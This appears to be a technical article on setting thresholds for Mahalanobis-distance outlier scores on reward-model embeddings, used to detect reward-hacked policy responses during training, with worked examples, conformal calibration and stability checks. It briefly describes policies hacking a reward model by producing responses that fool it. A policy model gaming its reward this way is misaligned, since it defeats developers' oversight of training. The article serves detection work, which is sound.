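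When the foreground has fewer responses than dimensions, how the two fits are regularised matters more than their size. Suppose there are 2,000 foreground responses in 4,096 dimensions, a very large background, and true variances of 1 in both. If the developer uses a pseudo-inverse for the foreground, its 2,097 unseen directions add nothing to the foreground score but still add to the background score, which is subtracted from it. An extra squared deviation of 1,000 in those directions therefore lowers a response's relative score by 1,000, making the response look less like an outlier. If the developer instead adds a tiny ridge to the foreground covariance, those directions add millions to the foreground score, and the background score hardly matters.

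Using the same ridge for both fits prevents the reversal. In an unseen direction the foreground weight is 1/λ, and no background weight can exceed 1/λ, so the difference is never negative. λ should suit the foreground, because it has less data. Another option is to shrink the foreground covariance towards the background covariance instead of the identity. Directions that the small reference set doesn't cover then get their relative variances from the larger corpus. At full shrinkage, though, the two covariances are equal and only the linear score is left.

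### A test on hallucinations

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* comes closer to the scarce-data case. It compares 46 estimators of a language model's uncertainty on four tasks and three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, including a plain Mahalanobis distance, a relative one with C4 as the background, and robust density estimation. Each task had only 1,000 examples for fitting, and the 7-billion-parameter models have 4,096 dimensions, so the task covariance had zero variance in at least three quarters of directions. The published formulas for the plain and relative distances include no ridge.

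*Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) introduced robust density estimation to detect texts in which an attacker had swapped words to fool a classifier. The smallest eigenvalues of the BERT covariances were around 10⁻¹², far too small to invert the matrices reliably. The method therefore first reduces the dimensions with kernel PCA, a nonlinear version of PCA. It then applies the minimum covariance determinant, which searches for the subset of the reference set whose covariance has the smallest determinant, and so leaves out distant points. The reduction has to come first because, with fewer responses than dimensions, every subset has determinant zero, leaving nothing to minimise. Against word swaps, the method had the highest AUROC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model.

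On hallucinations all three distances failed. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three language models, where an outlier is a wrong or unsupported response:

| Task | Plain | Relative | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers based on supplied documents | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Short factual answers | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Long factual answers | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Questions about things that don't exist | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

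The plain and relative Mahalanobis distances were each among the five worst estimators in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model, and the robust distance was among them in 7. The paper's explanation is that a hallucinated response still comes from the same language model, so its embedding need not be unusual.

That would account for values near 0.5, but not for 0.27, which means hallucinated responses were usually closer to the reference mean than correct ones. Length is a plausible cause. In the task with supplied documents, longer responses contained more hallucinations, and token count alone predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.69. Each embedding was an average over all the tokens in a response, and an average over more tokens tends to lie closer to the overall mean. A reward model normally takes its embedding from a single token at the end, so this reversal may not occur there.

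The relative distance also differed from the original definition, because the comparison subtracted distances instead of squared distances. As a result, contributions from shared directions no longer cancel. If the squared distances are 500 and 400, the distances differ by 2.36. If a shared direction adds 10,000 to both squared distances, the difference between the distances falls to 0.49, while the difference between the squares stays at 100. A developer who takes a relative score from a software library should check which difference it computes.

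Hacked responses probably fall between these two tests. Optimizing a policy against a reward model is like a word-swapping attack in that both search for inputs that fool a model, and the search can lead far from ordinary text. But a fluent answer that merely leaves out a caveat is more like a hallucination, and the distances detected hallucinations no better than chance.

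## Which responses each method flags, and where to set the threshold

The same four responses can come out in a different order under each method, and a threshold that suits one score can be useless for another. Suppose that a small reference set gives sample eigenvalues of 100, 4, 0.04 and 0 along four directions, and that four new responses each deviate from the mean in one of them:

- A deviates by 30 in the first direction, which is 3 standard deviations.
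- B deviates by 5 in the second, or 2.5 standard deviations.
- C deviates by only 1 in the third, but that is 5 standard deviations.
- D deviates by 3 in the fourth, where the reference responses do not vary at all.

We also need the true variances to decide which responses should be flagged. Suppose the first three sample variances are correct, but the true variance in the fourth direction is 0.25, which the reference set was too small to show. D is then 6 standard deviations from the mean.

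### Four responses under every method

The threshold column gives the score that 1% of ordinary Gaussian responses with these true variances would exceed.

| Method | A | B | C | D | 1% threshold | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True covariance | 9.00 | 6.25 | 25.0 | 36.0 | 13.3 | C, D |
| Pseudo-inverse | 9.00 | 6.25 | 25.0 | 0 | 11.3 | C |
| Ridge, λ = 0.01 | 9.00 | 6.23 | 20.0 | 900 | 169 | D |
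| Ridge, λ = 1 | 8.91 | 5.00 | 0.96 | 9.00 | 8.6 | A, D |
| Ridge, λ = 10 | 8.18 | 1.79 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 6.4 | A |
| Linear shrinkage, α = 0.1 | 9.72 | 4.03 | 0.38 | 3.46 | 8.4 | A |
| Two principal components | 9.00 | 6.25 | 0 | 0 | 9.2 | None |
| Two components plus residual | 9.00 | 6.25 | 6.90 | 62.1 | 15 | D |
| Ridge, λ = 1, minus background | 7.91 | 0 | −0.04 | 8.00 | 6.1 | A, D |

The divisor in the residual row is 0.145, the average of 0.04 and 0.25 and the value held-out responses would give. With the same ridge of 1 added, the background variances are 900, 5, 1 and 9.

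The score flags both C and D only in the row that uses the true covariance. With the pseudo-inverse, it flags C, which departs slightly from the mean in a direction where ordinary responses hardly vary, such as a formatting habit they all share. It misses D completely because D differs from the mean only in a way that no reference response does.

A ridge of 0.01 has the opposite effect. Ordinary responses also deviate a little in the unseen fourth direction, and dividing those deviations by 0.01 makes them outweigh the other three directions and raises the threshold to 169. C still scores 20, more than A or B, but that is far below the threshold.

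As the ridge λ grows, the score approaches Euclidean distance. C falls from second place to last as λ increases from 0.07 to 0.125. A passes D at λ = 1.01, and B passes D at λ = 2.25. Linear shrinkage with α = 0.1 is equivalent to a ridge of 2.9 here, so it ranks the responses A, B, D, C. With this much shrinkage, the score flags large deviations along high-variance directions, which in preference data might mean an answer on a rare topic, but misses small, systematic changes.

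Two principal components also rank A first but do not flag it. Over two directions, 1.1% of ordinary responses score 9 or more, so A falls just short of the threshold. Adding the residual recovers D but not C, because the residual weights the third and fourth directions equally. Keeping three components and dividing the residual by 0.25 would reproduce the true scores exactly, but only because the sample eigenvalue of 0.04 happens to be correct here.

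Subtracting the background removes B because its direction has the same variance in both fits. The table has no row for InfoRM because its encoder selects directions by their relation to preference rather than their variance. InfoRM could detect D only if the encoder's output retained the fourth direction.

### Few outlying directions among many

Real embeddings have thousands of directions. Archimbaud, Nordhausen and Ruiz-Gazen (2016), in *ICS for Multivariate Outlier Detection with Application to Quality Control*, analysed outliers that differ from ordinary data in only a few directions. The average gap between an outlier's score and an ordinary one does not depend on the number of directions, p, but the gap's standard deviation grows like 2√p. They conclude that the outlier becomes unlikely to score higher as p grows, though strictly the chance falls towards one half, the same as guessing.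 If a hack adds 40 to the score, the AUROC is about 94% at p = 128 and about 62% at p = 4,096, even with a perfect covariance.

Invariant coordinate selection compares the ordinary covariance with a second one that gives distant points more weight, and keeps the directions in which the two differ most. In a simulation with 1,000 points, 20 of them outliers, the Mahalanobis distance separated the outliers from the other points less and less well as the dimension rose from 6 to 50, while the selected directions still separated them much better. The method needs more points than dimensions, and the outliers have to be in the data used to compute the two covariances. It would therefore suit a batch of the policy's responses in a low-dimensional learned space better than a clean reference set of raw embeddings.

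### The exact cutoff for Gaussian responses

The usual cutoff comes from the chi-squared distribution, which is correct only when the mean and covariance are known. When a developer estimates both from n independent Gaussian responses, with n > p, a fresh ordinary response has a score distributed as

d² ~ [p(n + 1)(n − 1) / (n(n − p))] · F(p, n − p).

*Data-Adaptive Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation* (Li and Jin, 2026) states this distribution and briefly proves it. An F variable is the ratio of two independent chi-squared variables, each divided by its degrees of freedom. Here the numerator reflects how far the new response lies from the mean, and the denominator reflects the error in the fitted covariance, which inflates the score when responses are few.

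At p = 128, the chi-squared cutoff for a 1% false-alarm rate is 168. Here is what it does to ordinary responses:

| Reference responses n | Correct 1% cutoff | Ordinary responses that score above 168 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 387 | 99% |
| 512 | 236 | 53% |
| 2,000 | 182 | 4.6% |
| 10,000 | 171 | 1.4% |

InfoRM's outlier share uses the same kind of cutoff, but Miao and colleagues saw a low share early in training, which suggests that their reference set was much larger than 256.

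The chi-squared cutoff gets worse as the dimension p rises, even when the number of responses per dimension stays fixed. With 39 responses per dimension at p = 4,096, the average score is 2.6% too high. Ordinary scores have a standard deviation of only about 2.2% of their mean, so the cutoff flags about 13% of ordinary responses. The excess in the average score is roughly p²/n, where n is the number of responses, and the standard deviation is √(2p). At p = 4,096, the two are equal when n is about 185,000, so the chi-squared cutoff needs several times that many responses. The F cutoff doesn't have this problem, as long as the responses are Gaussian and independent.

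Heavy tails can distort the cutoff as much as a small reference set can. *Calibration of robust covariance estimation under heavy tails* (2026) replaces the chi-squared distribution with the one that applies when the features follow a multivariate Student-t distribution, then corrects the cutoff for sample size by simulation. With 30 degrees of freedom, individual features look almost Gaussian, but at p = 128 the 1% cutoff rises from 168 to about 252, even when the covariance is known exactly. The Gaussian cutoff therefore flags about 14% of ordinary responses instead of 1%. To run the simulation, the developer must know how heavy the tails are, which is hard to judge from a small reference set.

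In general, no such law applies to a ridge score, because its distribution depends on the true eigenvalues, which are unknown. In the four-response example, the thresholds ranged from 6.1 to 169.

### Why reference responses cannot calibrate the score

A tempting shortcut is to score the reference responses themselves and take their 99th percentile. But each reference response has pulled the mean towards itself and widened the covariance in its own direction, so its score is too low. For Gaussian data, *Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* gives the exact law, which is a beta distribution:

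n d²/(n − 1)² ~ Beta(p/2, (n − p − 1)/2).

*Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019) uses this law to test whether data are Gaussian. Under the law, the 99th percentile of the reference scores is about 153 when p = 128 and n = 256. A threshold at that value would flag 99.8% of new ordinary responses, even more than the chi-squared cutoff would.

Quality engineers have long set separate limits for measurements that went into the fit and for new ones. JMP's *Statistical Details for Individual Observations* (2025), a manual page for statistical software, uses a beta limit for the fitted measurements and an F limit for new ones. A developer can use the beta limit to help clean the reference set and the F limit to screen the policy's responses.

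For text classification, *Class Distillation with Mahalanobis Contrast* (2025) instead adds the new item to the data, refits the mean and covariance, and compares the item's score with a beta cutoff. For Gaussian data, this gives the same decisions as the F cutoff because the score with the item included increases with the score without it. But when there are fewer responses than dimensions, every item in the fit gets the same score, so the test can't identify outliers.

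### Conformal thresholds

A conformal threshold needs no formula for the distribution. The developer fits the score on one set of responses, then scores m ordinary responses from other prompts, called the calibration set. A new response gets the p-value

(1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (m + 1),

and the developer flags it if this is at most 0.01. The smallest possible value is 1/(m + 1), so a 1% rate requires at least 99 calibration responses. With exactly 99, a response gets a flag only if it scores higher than all of them. If the new response is ordinary, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it comes first is 1%.

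The argument requires the calibration responses and an ordinary new response to be exchangeable, meaning interchangeable before anyone looks at their scores. The false-alarm rate then stays at or below 1% on average, even if the covariance is inaccurate or the embeddings are not Gaussian, and whichever ridge the developer chose. A poor covariance does make the score catch fewer outliers.

For a reward model, exchangeability has some practical consequences:

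- Responses to one prompt are correlated, so the calibration set should contain one response per prompt.
- The reward model must not have trained on the calibration prompts, or their embeddings may cluster more tightly than new ones do. Because calibration needs no preference labels, the easiest solution is to generate fresh responses to new prompts.
- The developer must choose λ, k and any other setting without looking at the calibration scores. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, stress that the scoring rule has to stay fixed from then on. Their software package can calibrate a detector that someone has already fitted.
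- The source of the calibration responses decides what the 1% means. With responses from the preference data, the rate applies to responses like those. An ordinary response from a policy with a different style may get a flag far more often.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and a developer has just one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that an unlucky set can produce too many false alarms for as long as it stays in use. With 99 calibration responses, the actual false-alarm rate exceeds 2% for 13.5% of possible sets and 3% for about 5% of them. With 999 responses, it exceeds 2% for about 0.5% of sets.

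Bates and colleagues construct more cautious p-values that are valid for the particular calibration set with a chosen probability. In a simple version for a single threshold, the developer flags only responses that score higher than every calibration response. In that case, 299 calibration responses are enough to be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%.

### When the prompts change

If the policy's mix of prompts differs from the calibration set's, weighting the calibration scores can make the two comparable again. For example, if 10% of the calibration prompts and 30% of the policy's prompts are about code, each calibration score from a code prompt counts three times as much as before, and each of the others counts 0.7/0.9 as much. Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that weights cannot help with kinds of prompts that the calibration set does not cover.

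The weights should depend only on the prompts. A classifier trained to tell the calibration data from the new data can also estimate them, but if its inputs include the responses' embeddings, it will give large weights to calibration responses that resemble common hacks. Those responses have high scores, so they raise the threshold, and fewer hacks are flagged.

### Flagging many responses at once

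Even a threshold that achieves its intended 1% false positive rate can produce many false flags. Suppose 20 of 1,000 responses from a policy are hacked and the score flags 10 of them. It also flags about 10 of the 980 ordinary responses, so about half of the flags are wrong.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of flags that are wrong to q, a level the developer chooses. It sorts the p-values of the N responses in the batch, finds the largest j for which the j-th smallest p-value is at most jq/N, and flags the responses with the j smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this limit holds for conformal p-values, even though they all depend on the same calibration set.

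The procedure needs many calibration responses. With 99, no p-value can be below 0.01, so for N = 1,000 and q = 10%, the procedure flags nothing unless at least 100 responses score higher than every calibration response. With 999 calibration responses, 10 such responses are enough.

Other ways of combining p-values can fail. Fisher's method sums their logarithms to test whether a batch contains any outliers, and it assumes that the p-values are independent. Bates and colleagues show that when the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time. This matters to a developer who monitors a policy during training and wants one verdict per batch, since batches are often much larger than the calibration set.

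### Splitting scarce data

Setting responses aside for calibration makes the threshold valid but leaves fewer responses for estimating the covariance. How much this weakens the score's ability to detect outliers depends on how close n is to p. In the earlier example with 128 dimensions, an outlier with a true score of 200 stood out by 3.1 standard deviations when all 256 responses went into the fit. With 99 responses used for calibration and 157 for the fit, it stands out by only 1.8.

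A ridge should reduce the loss from holding out prompts. The loss may be small anyway when n is far below p. For example, a team with 1,000 pairs that holds out 99 prompts fits the covariance on 1,802 responses instead of 2,000.

Cross-fitting leaves more data for each fit. The developer divides the prompts into, say, ten groups, fits the score ten times, leaving out a different group each time, and scores each group with the fit that left it out. Each fit then uses about 230 of the 256 responses, and the outlier stands out by 2.9 standard deviations.

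Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, compared such schemes with an even split on eight datasets. The table shows the share of outliers found by a nearest-neighbour detector on the four smallest, when the target was at most 10% wrong flags:

| Dataset | Items | Even split | Ten-fold | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBC | 223 | 7% | 59% | 60% |
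| Ionosphere | 351 | 1% | 26% | 28% |
| WDBC | 367 | 38% | 77% | 77% |
| Breast | 683 | 35% | 74% | 77% |

Most of the gain comes from having more calibration scores, which allows smaller p-values. The advantage shrank on the larger datasets. None of the detectors used a Mahalanobis score, and these datasets have at most 33 features, so the sizes of the gains do not carry over to embeddings.

Cross-fitting also has no exact guarantee, because the fits share data. To score a new response, the developer can refit on all the data and compare the new score with the cross-fitted ones, or keep all ten fits and compare the new response with each calibration response under the fit that left that calibration response out. Hennhöfer and Preisach prefer the second method on theoretical grounds. In their tests the first was usually fine, but in one case, with a bootstrap scheme, 18.9% of the flags were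 wrong on average instead of 10%.

When n is close to p, refitting the Mahalanobis score on all 256 responses errs in the other direction, leaving the threshold too high. Ten-fold cross-validation gives a 1% threshold of about 450, because its fits to 230 responses inflate scores more than a fit to 256 does. The refitted score needs a threshold of 387. At 450, it would flag fewer than 0.1% of ordinary responses and miss many outliers.

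Leaving out one prompt at a time nearly removes this mismatch. Hennhöfer and Preisach skipped leave-one-out on their larger datasets because it takes too much computation, but with Theiler's shortcut it takes little for a Mahalanobis score. Leaving out both responses to a prompt requires only a small extra correction.

A developer can avoid splitting entirely by using full conformal inference, which adds the new response to the reference set, fits the score to all n + 1 responses and ranks the new response among them. Every response influences the fit in the same way, so the guarantee is exact. With 1,000 reference responses at p = 4,096, this takes about 21 million multiplications per new response, compared with 17 million for an ordinary score, because the inverse can be updated for the added response without being recomputed.

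Full conformal inference requires a ridge if n is below p, because under the pseudo-inverse all n + 1 responses would tie and the test would never flag anything. It also requires one response per prompt and a reference set that the reward model did not train on. Cross-fitting requires such a reference set too, since refitting the covariance does not undo the reward model's training. For most teams, a few hundred generated responses to new prompts are therefore a better calibration set than anything they can recover from the preference pairs.

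### Checking whether the flags are stable

A valid threshold sets how many ordinary responses get flagged, but not which ones. If another reference set of the same size would have flagged different responses, the flags depend more on which reference data were sampled than on the responses themselves.

For Gaussian data we can calculate how bad this gets. Suppose that two developers each fit the plain score to their own n responses and set a correct 1% threshold. The variance of ordinary scores under one fit is proportional to 1/(1 − p/n)³, but the part that the two fits share is proportional only to 1/(1 − p/n)². The two scores of an ordinary response therefore correlate at about 1 − p/n, which gives the following overlap:

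| Responses per dimension | Correlation of scores | One developer's false alarms that the other also flags |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 13% |
| 8 | 0.88 | 49% |
| 39 | 0.97 | 76% |

With two responses per dimension, the two developers would review almost entirely different false alarms, but both would still flag an extreme outlier.

With only one reference set, a developer can imitate this comparison by resampling:

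1. Fix a test batch of a few thousand policy responses, and a calibration set whose prompts take no part in any fit.
2. Draw prompts from the reference set at random with replacement, keeping all the responses to a prompt together, until there are as many prompts as before. Refit the mean and covariance, and choose λ or k again by the same rule. Repeat this perhaps 50 times.
3. Set a separate threshold for each fit on the calibration set, so that differences in scale do not matter.
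4. For each pair of fits, divide the number of responses that both flag by the number that at least one flags. Also record how often each single response gets a flag.
5. Go back to the full reference set and repeat the scoring with λ ten times smaller and ten times larger, or with half and twice as many components.
6. Read the responses whose status changes.

A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the prompts. If the reference set has two responses per dimension, each refit has only about 1.3 distinct responses per dimension. If the reference set has fewer than about 1.6 per dimension, the resampled covariance is singular even when the original was not. The plain score may therefore look less stable than it is. The overlap is more useful for comparing settings on the same data than on its own.

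Li and Jin measured such overlap after changing a tuning setting, the subset size, rather than after resampling. They applied the minimum covariance determinant, the subset-based robust estimator, to satellite radar readings with three values for each of 1,573 pixels. Subsets of 788 and 1,179 pixels each led to 108 exclusions, and both versions excluded 105 of the 111 pixels that either excluded. Using their own rule, Li and Jin chose a subset of 1,569 pixels, which led to only 51 exclusions. All three versions excluded the eight pixels that the dataset's documentation lists as clear outliers.

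On 100 counterfeit banknotes with six measurements each, the same three rules excluded 21, 18 and 15 notes. The two datasets have about 520 and 17 observations per dimension, far more than most sets of preference pairs have, yet the number of exclusions still varied by up to a factor of two between rules. Li and Jin also cite a method by Heng and colleagues (2026) that chooses the subset size by how much the result changes between bootstrap samples.

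When a response changes status, it helps to split its score into the parts from the top components, the low-variance directions and the unseen directions. A response flagged only at small λ, with nearly all of its score from unseen directions, resembles D. The next step is to compare its squared deviation in those directions with that of the calibration responses. Looking only along the response's own unseen deviation would be a mistake, because with 2,097 unseen directions of equal variance, every ordinary response lies about 46 standard deviations out along its own deviation.

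A response resembles C if it loses its flag as λ grows and its score comes mostly from low-variance directions. The response may have broken a real regularity, or the sample eigenvalue may be too small. Measuring the variance of the calibration responses along the same eigenvectors can distinguish these cases, because those eigenvectors depend on neither the calibration set nor the new response. With 99 calibration responses, each variance estimate has a standard error of about 14%.

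High overlap is not a reason to prefer a setting. A very large ridge gives almost the same flags on every bootstrap sample because the scores then hardly depend on the estimated covariance, and in the four-response example it misses both C and D every time.
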